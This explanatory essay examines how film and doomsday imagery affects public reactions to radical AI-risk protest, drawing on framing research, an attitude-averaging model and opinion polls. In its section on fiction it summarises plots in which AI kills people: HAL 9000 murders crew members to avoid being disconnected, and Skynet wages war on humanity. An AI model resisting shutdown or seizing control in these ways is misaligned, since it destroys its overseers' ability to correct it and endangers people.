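# How science fiction and doomsday images shape public reactions to AI risk and to radical protest about it

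## What does it mean for AI risk to be familiar but not salient, and why does that matter for protest?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For decades, mainly novelists, film-makers and a small group of researchers explored the idea. It made the news in 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.

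The people who worry most about AI risk used to work largely out of public view. As the news site Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, some of them now want to copy the climate movement and build broad public support, and groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI campaign publicly. Part of that campaigning is radical protest, which uses disruptive or extreme but nonviolent tactics such as blockades and hunger strikes.

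Many people who walk past a protest about AI risk have seen *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, but few have read an argument about the risk. They may know nothing about the subject and first learn of it from the protest. Or they may have had a picture of machine catastrophe since childhood, seldom think about it, and interpret the protest through it. Campaigners will plan differently depending on which they believe.

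### Caring about an issue and having a picture of it

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important or has in mind when judging politics. Repairing the town bridge has low salience for a voter who agrees it is needed but chooses a mayor based on the candidates' views on schools. Salience is relative because nobody can attend to everything. Political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison pointed out in Good Authority (2024) that a very hot summer can push crime or health care down people's lists even though nothing about either issue has changed.

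Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Kustov and Dennison noted that the answers mix up how important an issue is with how badly people think things are going, and that some respondents name what they suppose other people worry about. If pollsters instead ask how much each issue matters to respondents personally, people can call every issue very important. Neither question measures whether respondents have ever imagined the problem.

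An issue is familiar to people if they already have images, stories or beliefs about it, however little they care about it. Someone who lives five hundred miles from the sea can picture a shark attack in detail from films, but will never cast a vote about sharks. AI risk may be familiar in this way. In a 2026 poll of American voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

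A blank-slate issue is one on which people have no prior images or beliefs, so the first thing they encounter largely forms their impression. A change in the rules for licensing wells might be an example, since most residents' views would come mostly from the first leaflet they received about it. A familiar issue of low salience is easy to mistake for a blank slate. If people don't mention AI when a pollster asks about the country's problems, it could be either one.

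### Fitting new things into old patterns

In psychology, a schema is a stored pattern of linked ideas that a person uses to interpret new information and fill in what is missing. If a friend mentions eating out last night, the listener assumes there was a menu, a waiter and a bill. Schemas can even produce false memories. W. F. Brewer and J. C. Treyens had people wait in an academic's office and later asked them what was in it. Some remembered books, although there were none in the room.

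The science-fiction schema is the expectation, learned from films and stories, that machines will rebel against people. If someone's version also includes a scientist whose warnings everyone ignores until it is too late, that person can easily see a protester in the same flattering light.

Assimilation is interpreting something new as an instance of a schema one already has. Passers-by who see people in orange vests digging up a road will assume they are a repair crew and walk on, even if the diggers are stealing copper cable. People tend to try assimilation first, but sometimes the new thing fits so badly that they have to change the schema instead.

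A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some features and so suggests what kind of issue it is. A council can present the same road scheme as safer streets for children or as forty lost parking spaces. Schemas are in people's heads, whereas frames are in news reports, placards and company statements. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a question of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who saw the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The result also shows that a frame can shift judgments even on a subject about which nearly every American has firm beliefs.

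The doomsday frame is the one to watch in AI protest. It presents a warning as a prophecy of the end of the world, and the people involved as prophets and believers. A reporter can use this frame without writing anything false, since calling the marchers "believers" is almost enough to create it.

### The case for treating AI risk as a blank slate

People on online AI safety forums have argued for years over whether protest does harm. Thane Ruthenis's *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) is the fullest statement of the worry that it does. Ruthenis thinks AI may well kill everyone and wants the general public to hear about the risk, but objects to protesting too early.

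According to Ruthenis's summary of earlier research, persuasion works best on people who know little about the subject, and works best the first time. A failed attempt leaves the listener knowing more and harder to persuade. Ruthenis also describes public opinion on AI as "mostly the null value". If both points hold, a movement gets one good chance to persuade each member of the public, and a small, strange protest wastes it, because people would first hear about AI catastrophe as an idea held by "those crazy fringe protestors".

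Ruthenis also doubts that early protests can grow. In the post's simple model, the first protest draws people willing to protest without any support, the next draws those who need a few companions, and later ones draw those who need a crowd. Protests grow this way only if many people already share the concern. An organiser replied to the post that attendance at the San Francisco protests had held steady at 25 to 40, though more cities were joining in.

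In the exchange that followed, Ruthenis said that an unknown cause should make matters worse. People are instinctively wary of an organised group that has gathered in person to oppose something, and more so when its cause looks weird at a glance, because weird people are hard to predict. A flyer can lead its reader to expert support, but an onlooker across the road learns very little from a shouting group. The onlooker cannot tell careful people from a mob, and a hostile article can then turn unease into dislike. Some of the actual demands add to the problem because they are hard to take in quickly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives as typical the demand that chief executives commit to a pause on condition that everyone else does too.

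*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, another forum post, blames the look of activism itself. Its writer has met PauseAI members, likes them, and grants that they do not destroy artworks or shut down public services, but objects that they borrow the slogans and style of people who do. The post claims that this will soon repel more people than it attracts, and one of the first replies was a dry "huge if true". The post offers no data for the claim.

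The protest organiser called the fear of backfire baseless and said that big protests grow out of small ones. Other commenters disputed the second claim, saying that the German and internet-freedom protests they had experienced seemed to have started large. Nobody on either side had measured how bystanders react. The closest thing to data was a PauseAI volunteer's report that people handing out flyers find between a quarter and a half of the public open to the idea of extinction risk or already aware of it. The volunteer added that passers-by are most suspicious when they think the campaigner is *in favour* of AI. These are an interested party's rough recollections, but they suggest that the share of people open to the idea or aware of it is not negligible.

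Ruthenis's own post also fits poorly with the word "null." It cites polls in which broad majorities across party lines agree that AI threatens human existence once somebody directs their attention to it, which means the risk has low salience. The wariness that Ruthenis describes comes from stored associations with vandals, rioters and cranks. These associations reflect an activist stereotype, the common picture of activists as eccentric, militant or hostile, whatever their cause. So the onlooker in the blank-slate view still interprets the protest through a schema, but one about activists rather than machines.

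A narrower version of the worry remains. People can be familiar with AI risk through many images of killer machines and still have no beliefs about the groups that campaign against it, so a first impression of those groups could still stick.

### From film images to public support in four steps

The opposing claim, that old images shape how people take in AI protest, is really a chain of four claims:

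1. People hold images of AI catastrophe and of the end of the world, mostly from films and stories.
2. These images become active when AI risk comes up.
3. Once active, they govern how people read a protest.
4. That reading moves support for the protesters, for more moderate groups, or for their shared aims.

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a plausible explanation of why people think of science fiction when they consider AI risk. People judge unfamiliar problems by the examples that come to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. History has hardly any examples of a new technology ending the world, so people borrow from fiction. Experts do this too. Drezner noted that Ian Hogarth, an investor and co-author of a yearly report on the state of AI, referred to *Jurassic Park*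 in a newspaper essay warning about the technology. Drezner was surprised that people don't refer to *The Terminator* more often. His explanation relies on general psychology and a few prominent cases, so it doesn't show how many ordinary people make the connection.

At the second step, robots also compete with other things that AI now brings to mind. One reply to Ruthenis described office workers whose bosses make them use AI tools that do not work and then blame them for the failures. To these workers, a speaker who says AI is advancing fast sounds like the boss. They may know the *Terminator* films well and still interpret an AI protest through a schema about bad management.

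The third step has better evidence, at least for the general principle that what people already believe affects what they see in a protest. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a case where demonstrators were suing the police for breaking up their protest. Everyone watched the same video, but the researchers told half of them that it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the rule that then barred openly gay people from serving. Kahan wrote in *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, on the Cultural Cognition Project's site, that the team cut the video from 90 minutes of real footage and first checked with judges and lawyers that either story was believable. People with opposed cultural outlooks disagreed about facts, such as whether the demonstrators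 had screamed in pedestrians' faces or blocked their way. So did people who shared an outlook but had heard different stories about the cause.

Kahan and colleagues studied deep moral commitments on two of the most divisive subjects in American life, so their findings may not apply to AI protest. A memory of a film is much weaker than such a commitment, and it does not obviously lead anyone to take a side.

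A movement's radical wing can change support for its moderate wing or its aims, which researchers call the radical flank effect. If a resident chains himself to a tree that the council wants to fell, the residents' association with its petition may seem more reasonable to deal with, or the whole street may look unhinged. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found the first of these effects in experiments on the animal rights and climate movements.

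Some onlookers drop out at each step in the chain. If three-quarters of those remaining passed each of the first three steps (an invented figure), only about 42% of all onlookers would end up interpreting the protest through film or doomsday images.

### A weighted average of old and new impressions

The psychologist Norman Anderson developed a simple model of how people combine what they already think with what they have just learned. For one prior impression and one new event it reads:

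A = (w0·s0 + w1·s1) / (w0 + w1)

A is the resulting attitude. Each s is a value, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a piece of information is, and each w is a weight, meaning how much that information counts. The subscript 0 marks the prior and 1 marks the protest. According to *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model* (Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto, 2010), Anderson's first version of the model, from 1959, had a term for a person's opinion before hearing a communication, and w0 and s0 grew out of it. Anderson's prior could be the net result of many mental elements, so it can represent the combined effect of half-remembered films.

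A is a person's attitude to the campaign against AI risk, on a scale from −10 to +10. Every number here is invented. The protest has weight 1 throughout.

| Onlooker | w0 | s0 (attitude before) | s1 (value of the protest) | A (attitude after) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no prior | 0.2 | 0 | −6 | −5 | −5 |
| Strong, neutral prior | 3 | 0 | −6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Strong, mildly favourable prior | 3 | +2 | −6 | 0 | −2 |
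| The same, but the protest looks like a cult | 3 | +2 | −9 | −0.75 | −2.75 |

The first onlooker is the kind Ruthenis worries about. Almost nothing else affects this person's attitude, so an ugly protest largely determines it: (0.2 × 0 + 1 × −6) / 1.2 = −5. The third onlooker dislikes the protest just as much but ends at zero: (3 × 2 + 1 × −6) / 4 = 0. In the last row, the onlooker is familiar with images of doomsday sects, and the protest reminds them of one. This lowers the protest's value from −6 to −9 and the onlooker's attitude from 0 to −0.75.

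Rearranged, the formula gives the change in attitude as w1/(w0 + w1) multiplied by (s1 − s0). The fraction is how much of the gap between the old attitude and the new information the person closes. It is five-sixths for the onlooker with almost no prior and a quarter for people with a strong prior.

A prior therefore dilutes the protest, by shrinking the fraction, and can also change what the protest seems to be, by shifting s1. In the table, dilution has much the larger effect. For the cult reading to lower attitudes toward the campaign by the full five points, the protest would need a value of −18, on a scale that stops at −10. But the table holds the protest's weight fixed, which may understate the damage. According to one long-standing account of how people form impressions, they give unfavourable information more weight. If a protest that looks like a cult is also harder to forget, so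 that w1 rises from 1 to 3, the attitude drops from +2 to −3.5 and dilution no longer protects the campaign.

It is unclear whether s1 shifts with the prior; in the plain averaging model it does not. In a dissertation on first impressions, Garlick gave participants a description of a stranger as, say, pleasant or unpleasant, or no description at all, then showed them a video of the stranger answering scripted questions. Some of the answers fitted the description and others contradicted it. A competing model predicted that the description would interact with the behaviour, but weighted averaging best fitted judgments of how good or bad the stranger was. Kahan and colleagues, however, found that people saw different events in the same video. The two results are compatible if a noisy street scene leaves much more room for interpretation than scripted answers do. A protest by an unfamiliar group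 is more like the street scene.

The effect of familiarity on w0 is harder to judge, because a person can know many images of machine catastrophe and still give them little weight. Someone who regards *The Terminator* as nonsense has a vivid picture of catastrophe but gives it almost no weight when judging a real policy, so their w0 could be 0.2 or lower. Low salience may also lower w0, since people have had little reason to connect the images with anything they believe. "Familiar but not salient" is therefore compatible with all four rows of the table, including the first.

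The weight of film images would be difficult to measure. According to Noventa and colleagues, researchers have no general rule for handling w0 and s0. Even a small experiment that crosses two factors with two levels each yields only four average responses from which to estimate ten unknowns, so any figure for that weight relies on assumptions.

### Cushioning, ridicule or vindication

If AI risk is familiar, a radical protest could meet at least three different receptions, and each would leave its own traces.

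Cushioning means only that prior images dilute the effect of a protest. People with strong prior images would change their views less after any protest, even a good one, than people without them. A researcher could use the response to a good protest to distinguish cushioning from simple sympathy with the cause.

Ridicule means that the images make onlookers value the protest less, because they take it for film fantasy or the work of a doomsday cult. If this happens, people who have the most film images in mind should judge a given protest more harshly than others, news reports and comments should frequently mention killer robots and prophets, and a story with a doomsday framing should hurt the protest more than a neutral one.

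Vindication has the opposite effect. The hunger striker reminds the onlooker of the scientist who is ignored at the start of the story and later proved right, so the onlooker values the protest more. Under the averaging model, the protest improves someone's attitude toward the campaign only if they rate it above their existing attitude. If their attitude is +2, a mildly good protest rated +1 would lower it to +1.75. If people added impressions instead of averaging them, the same protest would raise it.

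If the blank-slate view is right, support should fall sharply, and most sharply among people who have heard the least about AI, whatever science fiction they have watched. The drop should shrink as the public learns more.

A protest can also succeed in a way the formula leaves out. The PauseAI volunteer who answered Ruthenis recalled disliking the methods of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads, but thinking that more did need to be done about the climate. If many people react like that, salience rises while approval of the protesters falls, and a survey that measures only approval will make the protest look like a failure.

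Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If a study finds no change in average support after a blockade, the protest may have left everyone unmoved, as cushioning predicts. Or half the audience may have seen a cult and the other half a prophet whom events will prove right, and the two reactions cancelled out. Researchers could separate these cases only by breaking down the results by the images people already had in mind.

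## What images of AI catastrophe do people already carry?

Most fictional machine catastrophes reuse a few plots, the oldest of which is more than a century older than the computer. Religious stories about the end of the world are a separate set of images, relevant mainly to the accusation that AI protesters belong to a cult.

### Four plots

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist named Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature, recoils from it and abandons it. Out of loneliness and a desire for revenge, the creature kills people Victor loves over the next few years. The creature is made of flesh, but the novel already includes a fear of human extinction. Victor destroys the half-finished mate he is making for the creature, partly because he fears their descendants might threaten the human race.

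Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", replaced the single creature with a workforce. A factory sells artificial workers made of synthetic flesh. After years of service, they revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. This is the only one of the four plots in which humanity loses outright.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a voice and a camera eye but no body. After two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating crew members to protect itself and its mission. The surviving astronaut, acting alone, shuts HAL down by climbing into its core and removing its memory by hand.

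In *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet decides within a microsecond that all people are a threat. It starts a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with robots for decades. The survivors win, so Skynet sends a humanoid machine back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother.

Someone who knew only these stories would expect a hostile machine to have a motive people understand, such as resentment or self-defence, and would probably picture it with a body. They would also expect a fight that people could win, since even Skynet, which decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, ends up in a war lasting decades.

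Storytellers have practical reasons for these choices. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on four workshops with more than 150 specialists, pointed out that people take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs. Films also need actors, conflict is easier to dramatise than harmony, and studios like to fund films that resemble earlier ones. One workshop heard about an analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

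Fiction also has plenty of helpful machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, reviewed 300 works, mostly Western and in English, and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs (summarised in Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*). For example, the hope that AI will spare people work goes with the fear that it will make them useless. The hope that AI will protect a way of life goes with the fear of an uprising, in which it escapes control and sets out to destroy humanity. The review covers stories that people could have encountered, but gives little evidence of which ones they remember.

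### Recognising a story and thinking of it

Researchers have tested what people remember by describing a story and asking whether respondents know it (a prompted question), and by asking about AI and letting people answer in their own words (an unprompted one). People may recognise a film plot that they would not recall unprompted, just as many could pick Canberra from a list as the capital of Australia but could not name it without the list. Prompted answers therefore help to show whether people hold images of AI catastrophe at all, but unprompted answers are better evidence that the images come to mind.

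Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online for their 2019 paper *Scary Robots*, weighting the results to represent the UK. They first asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% described computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Two of them named *The Terminator*, and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title. That film is about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him.

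The researchers then showed respondents eight one-sentence stories based on the hopes and fears in the earlier review. The uprising story was familiar to 44%, making it the third most familiar after stories about people relying too much on machines that replace them (55%) and AI making daily life easier (53%).

That 44% is weaker evidence of film images than it looks. Respondents read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of revolt, killing or robots. The researchers asked whether they had heard this idea in the media or in conversation, so people who had only read it in a newspaper could have said yes. But the 14 mentions of fiction probably understate how many people had it in mind. People explaining a technology to a friend have little reason to bring up a film, and some of the robots they mentioned may have come from one. Cave and colleagues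 thought film and fiction partly explained why people confuse AI with robots.

Bode and colleagues described an AI uprising in terms much closer to the films, as a "malevolent super-intelligence" that "overthrows its creators". Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed about 510 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, and asked respondents which of four kinds of story about AI in war they knew. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan reported the Indian results in more detail in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). About 60% of Indian respondents knew the uprising story, and 77% knew the one in which AI produces smarter weapons. Even the least familiar story, about AI as a companion or guardian, reached 57%. Some respondents may have said yes to every story whether or not they knew it,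 which would inflate these figures.

The order of the questions probably helped too. Before the Indian respondents reached the four stories, they had seen a picture of a humanoid killer robot and ticked the films they had watched on a list that included *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. So even the answers they later gave in their own words were not really unprompted.

Despite this head start, Bode and colleagues found fewer references to particular stories than they had expected. Asked what the four stories left out, 43% of Japanese and 31% of French respondents said they did not know. Others worried that malicious people would use AI or that it would malfunction. The researchers suggested that the Terminator image might have less influence than many people assume.

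Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of unprompted answers in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and had them complete the phrase "AI is like". They grouped most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 categories, partly by computer and partly by hand. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and robots and assistants at 8% each. The robot category included references to the Terminator, but also descriptions of AI as a robot that tries to think and has no feelings. No category was about machines rebelling. The closest, at 2%, covered plants, ecosystems and other living things that might grow beyond human control.

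Most of these images were friendly. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score how warm each metaphor was, and every category except "thief" had a positive average. Metaphors of AI as a robot, assistant, teacher or friend became more common over the period. However, the scores measure people's choice of words, and the question steered respondents away from catastrophe, so someone who expects AI to take over could still answer that it works like a brain.

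None of these three surveys asked people to imagine an AI catastrophe and describe what they saw, which is the question most relevant to a protest. Robots and revolts would presumably come up much more often in answers to that question. The surveys support only the narrower conclusion that many people recognise the story of machines overpowering humanity, but few mention it when the subject is AI in general.

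### Fear without a plot

Some people feel uneasy about AI without connecting the feeling to a story. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI, 7.7% of those who answered expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Respondents to the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, also commonly chose words such as "scary", "worry" and "unsure" to express how AI made them feel. People like this are already uneasy about AI when they see a protest, but they have no particular film in mind to compare it to.

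People seem to fear AI more when it has a body. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) described research for the Royal Society in which members of the British public worried most that a robot would physically hurt them. They considered robots in the home riskier than AI systems used in policing or health care. This fits what people would learn from films about dangerous robots, but they also worried about self-driving cars, which they could fear without having seen films like *The Terminator*.

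### Terminators in the press

People who have never watched the Terminator films may still know the character from the news. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause, has complained about this for years. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first began warning about AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

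The Royal Society called the Terminator the image of choice for many British news outlets in discussions of AI safety. According to Cave and colleagues, tabloids often illustrate quite harmless news about AI with pictures of the T-800, the killer robot from the films. Headline writers have used the films too. An IBTimes UK article headlined *Rise of the Terminator?* reported a poll on killer robots and also discussed driverless cars and household help.

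News outlets are often criticised for illustrating AI with humanoid robots and brains. In *The robot or the brain?*, the communication researcher Irina Lock described the evidence for this as anecdotal and noted a lack of systematic studies. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), the best count so far, analysed 818 images from articles about AI published in six German print titles in 2019, 2022 and 2023. It found, however, that the dominant subject was human figures rather than robots.

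Javorsky could still be right about the institute's coverage. The German researchers looked at articles about AI in general, and an editor has fewer alternatives to a killer robot when illustrating a piece about human extinction than one about AI in hospitals. British tabloids may also choose different pictures from German newspapers. But "every article" is a campaigner's recollection, and campaigners are likely to remember pictures of the Terminator better than stock photographs of office workers. A count of pictures in British and American articles about AI risk would be more useful here than another count of AI coverage in general.

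Images of killer robots are likely to appear in discussions of military AI, since the subject is machines that kill. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Anna Nadibaidze, 2024) argues that people should look for alternatives to humanoid robots even in this context.

### Doraemon, Chitti and other robots

The Royal Society contrasted the Terminator, a familiar image of AI in Britain, with Doraemon, a blue robot cat who is probably the most familiar intelligent machine in Japan. Japanese readers also grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot hero, and Tetsujin-28, a giant remote-controlled robot. The Society suggested that Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool, and less often as a servant or slave, who would have more reason to revolt.

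The survey by Bode and colleagues partly fits this contrast. The uprising story was the second most influential in France, India and the United States, by respondents' own account, but had little influence in Japan. About a third of Japanese respondents said that none of the four stories had shaped their thinking. Yet growing up with Doraemon evidently did not make Japanese respondents comfortable with robot weapons. They were overwhelmingly negative about weaponised AI, and some objected to war of any kind.

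Some of the difference may also come from how people answer surveys. Japanese respondents chose "unsure" far more often than the others, and Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers. Few of the Japanese respondents named Japanese works, so the survey gives little direct evidence that they were thinking of Astro Boy or Doraemon.

Indian respondents were much more likely to name films. When the researchers asked about Indian popular media, more than a quarter named one, most often *Robot* (2010), its sequel *2.0*, or *Ra.One* (2011). In *Robot*, a scientist builds an android called Chitti for the Indian army, but dismantles it after it falls in love with his fiancée. A rival rebuilds Chitti with a chip that makes it malicious, and it builds an army of copies of itself. The scientist removes the chip, a court acquits him, and Chitti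 obediently dismantles itself. In the sequel, it returns to fight on the side of humans.

Viewers of *Robot* could easily conclude that a machine becomes dangerous when a bad person tampers with it, and that a good person can repair it. Some Indian respondents reasoned this way, writing that AI would be dangerous "in the wrong hands". A few mentioned the ancient epic *Mahabharata*. Bode and Mohan suggested that they were thinking of weapons such as the god Krishna's discus, which finds its target by itself and then returns. The discus is an image of an autonomous weapon that stays under its owner's command.

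There is little evidence on how generations differ. Cave and colleagues found no significant age difference in who had heard the uprising story, but they found larger gaps by sex and class. The story was familiar to 48% of men and 39% of women, and to 47% of people in the higher social grades and 39% in the lower ones. The class gap surprised them because tabloids so often feature the T-800, the robot from the Terminator films. They suspected that the gap between men and women arose because science fiction has long been written for teenage boys.

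A lack of age differences would make sense if each generation gets its own version of the story, as with the Terminator series, which began in 1984 and released its sixth film in 2019. Other studies found age differences in how people see machines, though not in whether they expect a revolt. In an older British Science Association poll, reported in Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*, people aged 18 to 24 were the most open-minded about robots, and over half of them thought robots would make good servants. Cheng and colleagues found that older Americans were more likely to describe AI in human terms. Neither study shows whether people who grew up with chatbots imagine an AI catastrophe differently from people who grew up with the Terminator films.

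People can hold several of these images at once. A study of science fiction, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sorted fictional AIs into four types, including "buddy" machines and systems that quietly run buildings and other infrastructure. Even the Terminator becomes a protector in the second film. Cheng and colleagues asked each person for a single metaphor, so we can't tell from their data how often one person holds both friendly and hostile images. But if 60% of the Indian respondents knew the uprising story and 57% knew the one about AI as a companion, at least 17% must have known both.

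Which image comes to mind may depend on the situation. A placard with a red-eyed metal skull will probably remind people of the Terminator. A protester who talks about chatbots may instead remind them of the assistant that helped with their tax return, and they may not understand why anyone is worried.

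## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how many treat it as a leading issue?

In polls, between a quarter and a half of Americans say that they expect machines to overpower humanity, or that they worry about it. Far fewer choose AI as one of the issues that matter most to them.

### Belief and priority in the same poll

To find out how closely the belief and the priority go together, a pollster has to ask the same people about both. The online magazine The Argument did so in a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Besides the 27% who thought extinction from AI likely and the 6% who put AI among their top two issues, Jain reported the overlap: 25% of voters did the first but not the second. Subtraction gives the remaining figures, as percentages of all voters:

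| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

On the poll's figures, believing that AI is likely to cause extinction hardly predicts whether a voter ranks AI among their top two issues. About 7% of voters with that belief do (2 in 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters (4 in 73). If the belief made no difference to the ranking, 1.6% of all voters would both hold the belief and rank AI in their top two (27% of 6%), and the poll found about 2%.

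The calculation is rough because the 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers and could be anything from 1% to 3%. At one extreme, about 4% of the voters who expect extinction rank AI high, compared with 7.5% of the others. At the other, the figures are 11% and 3%. So voters who expect extinction could be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as everyone else to make AI a priority. Even allowing for rounding, roughly nine in ten of the people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity chose two other issues.

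The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters who could pick only two issues, and picked the cost of living and health care, may still care a good deal about AI. The share of people who make extinction a priority may also be lower than the 2% who hold both views, since some of that 2% may have chosen AI because they fear for their jobs.

### "Likely", "concerned" and "impossible"

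The 27% is at the low end of published figures. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Some people objected that the earlier questions had put respondents in a gloomy mood. YouGov had just asked them whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development, and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

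YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It left out the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause to the end, and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%, so the earlier questions had probably made little difference.

The choice of question matters more. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology" instead of AI.

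| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible for AI to end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 10% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end it | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end it | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| At least somewhat concerned that it will end, from any cause | YouGov, April 2023 | 43% |
| At least somewhat concerned that a technology will end it | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
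| Human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |

A campaigner could cite the poll in the first row to claim that up to 90% of Americans think extinction from AI is possible, although some of them were unsure. A sceptic could cite the same poll to point out that only 18% were *very* concerned.

The 44% and the 27% are not evidence that fewer people now expect extinction, because the two polls used different methods. YouGov included people who thought it only somewhat likely, and asked about AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, after several questions about the end of humanity. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adult citizens.

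In 2023, the share of Americans who thought AI was likely to end the human race was almost the same as the share who were concerned about it. By contrast, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some may have believed they would be saved, or that nobody could do anything about it. So people can think the end of the world is likely without worrying about it, even when the idea comes from religion rather than film.

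The 41% for "a technology" is odd, because nuclear weapons are a technology too, and in 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but it seems more likely that the phrase "a technology" doesn't make people think of a particular disaster. If so, people's answers depend partly on whether the question mentions something they can picture.

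People may also have very different dates in mind. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, while 51% thought it was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand. A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity centuries from now can reasonably vote on more immediate issues, such as petrol prices.

AI was the fifth most worrying of the nine ways humanity could end, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, and a little ahead of an act of God and an asteroid.

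### Did the warnings of autumn 2026 make AI a leading issue?

All of these polls came before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press mentioned those calls in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) and wrote that the risk of AI escaping human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", had become a more pressing concern.

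In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. In a March survey, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI, as were 70% of those who said they knew hardly anything about it. This suggests that many people who know little about AI are already uneasy about it, though Quinnipiac did not ask what they were concerned about.

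In the autumn polls, large majorities favoured caution on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed by the AP-NORC polling centre between 24 and 28 September thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said that keeping it under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. In the same week, Quinnipiac found that 91% considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, EconoTimes, 2026). But respondents did not have to choose between AI and other concerns, such as food prices, when answering these questions.

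A smaller AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted between 8 and 12 October, compared issues. According to EconoTimes, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

The 6% in The Argument's poll and the 35% in AP-NORC's four months later are not directly comparable, because the polls covered different populations and allowed different numbers of answers. The Argument allowed only two choices, whereas AP-NORC's five figures add up to 337%, so its average respondent must have named more than three issues. Only a repeat of The Argument's question would show whether the 6% has grown.

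Gallup's October list of issues is even less helpful. Lydia Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that the economy, health care and the Iran war came first. The item closest to AI in EconoTimes' account of the poll is the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Thirty per cent of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. It is unclear whether Gallup also listed AI itself. If it did not, voters who fear extinction from AI but don't object to data centres could not express that fear in the poll.

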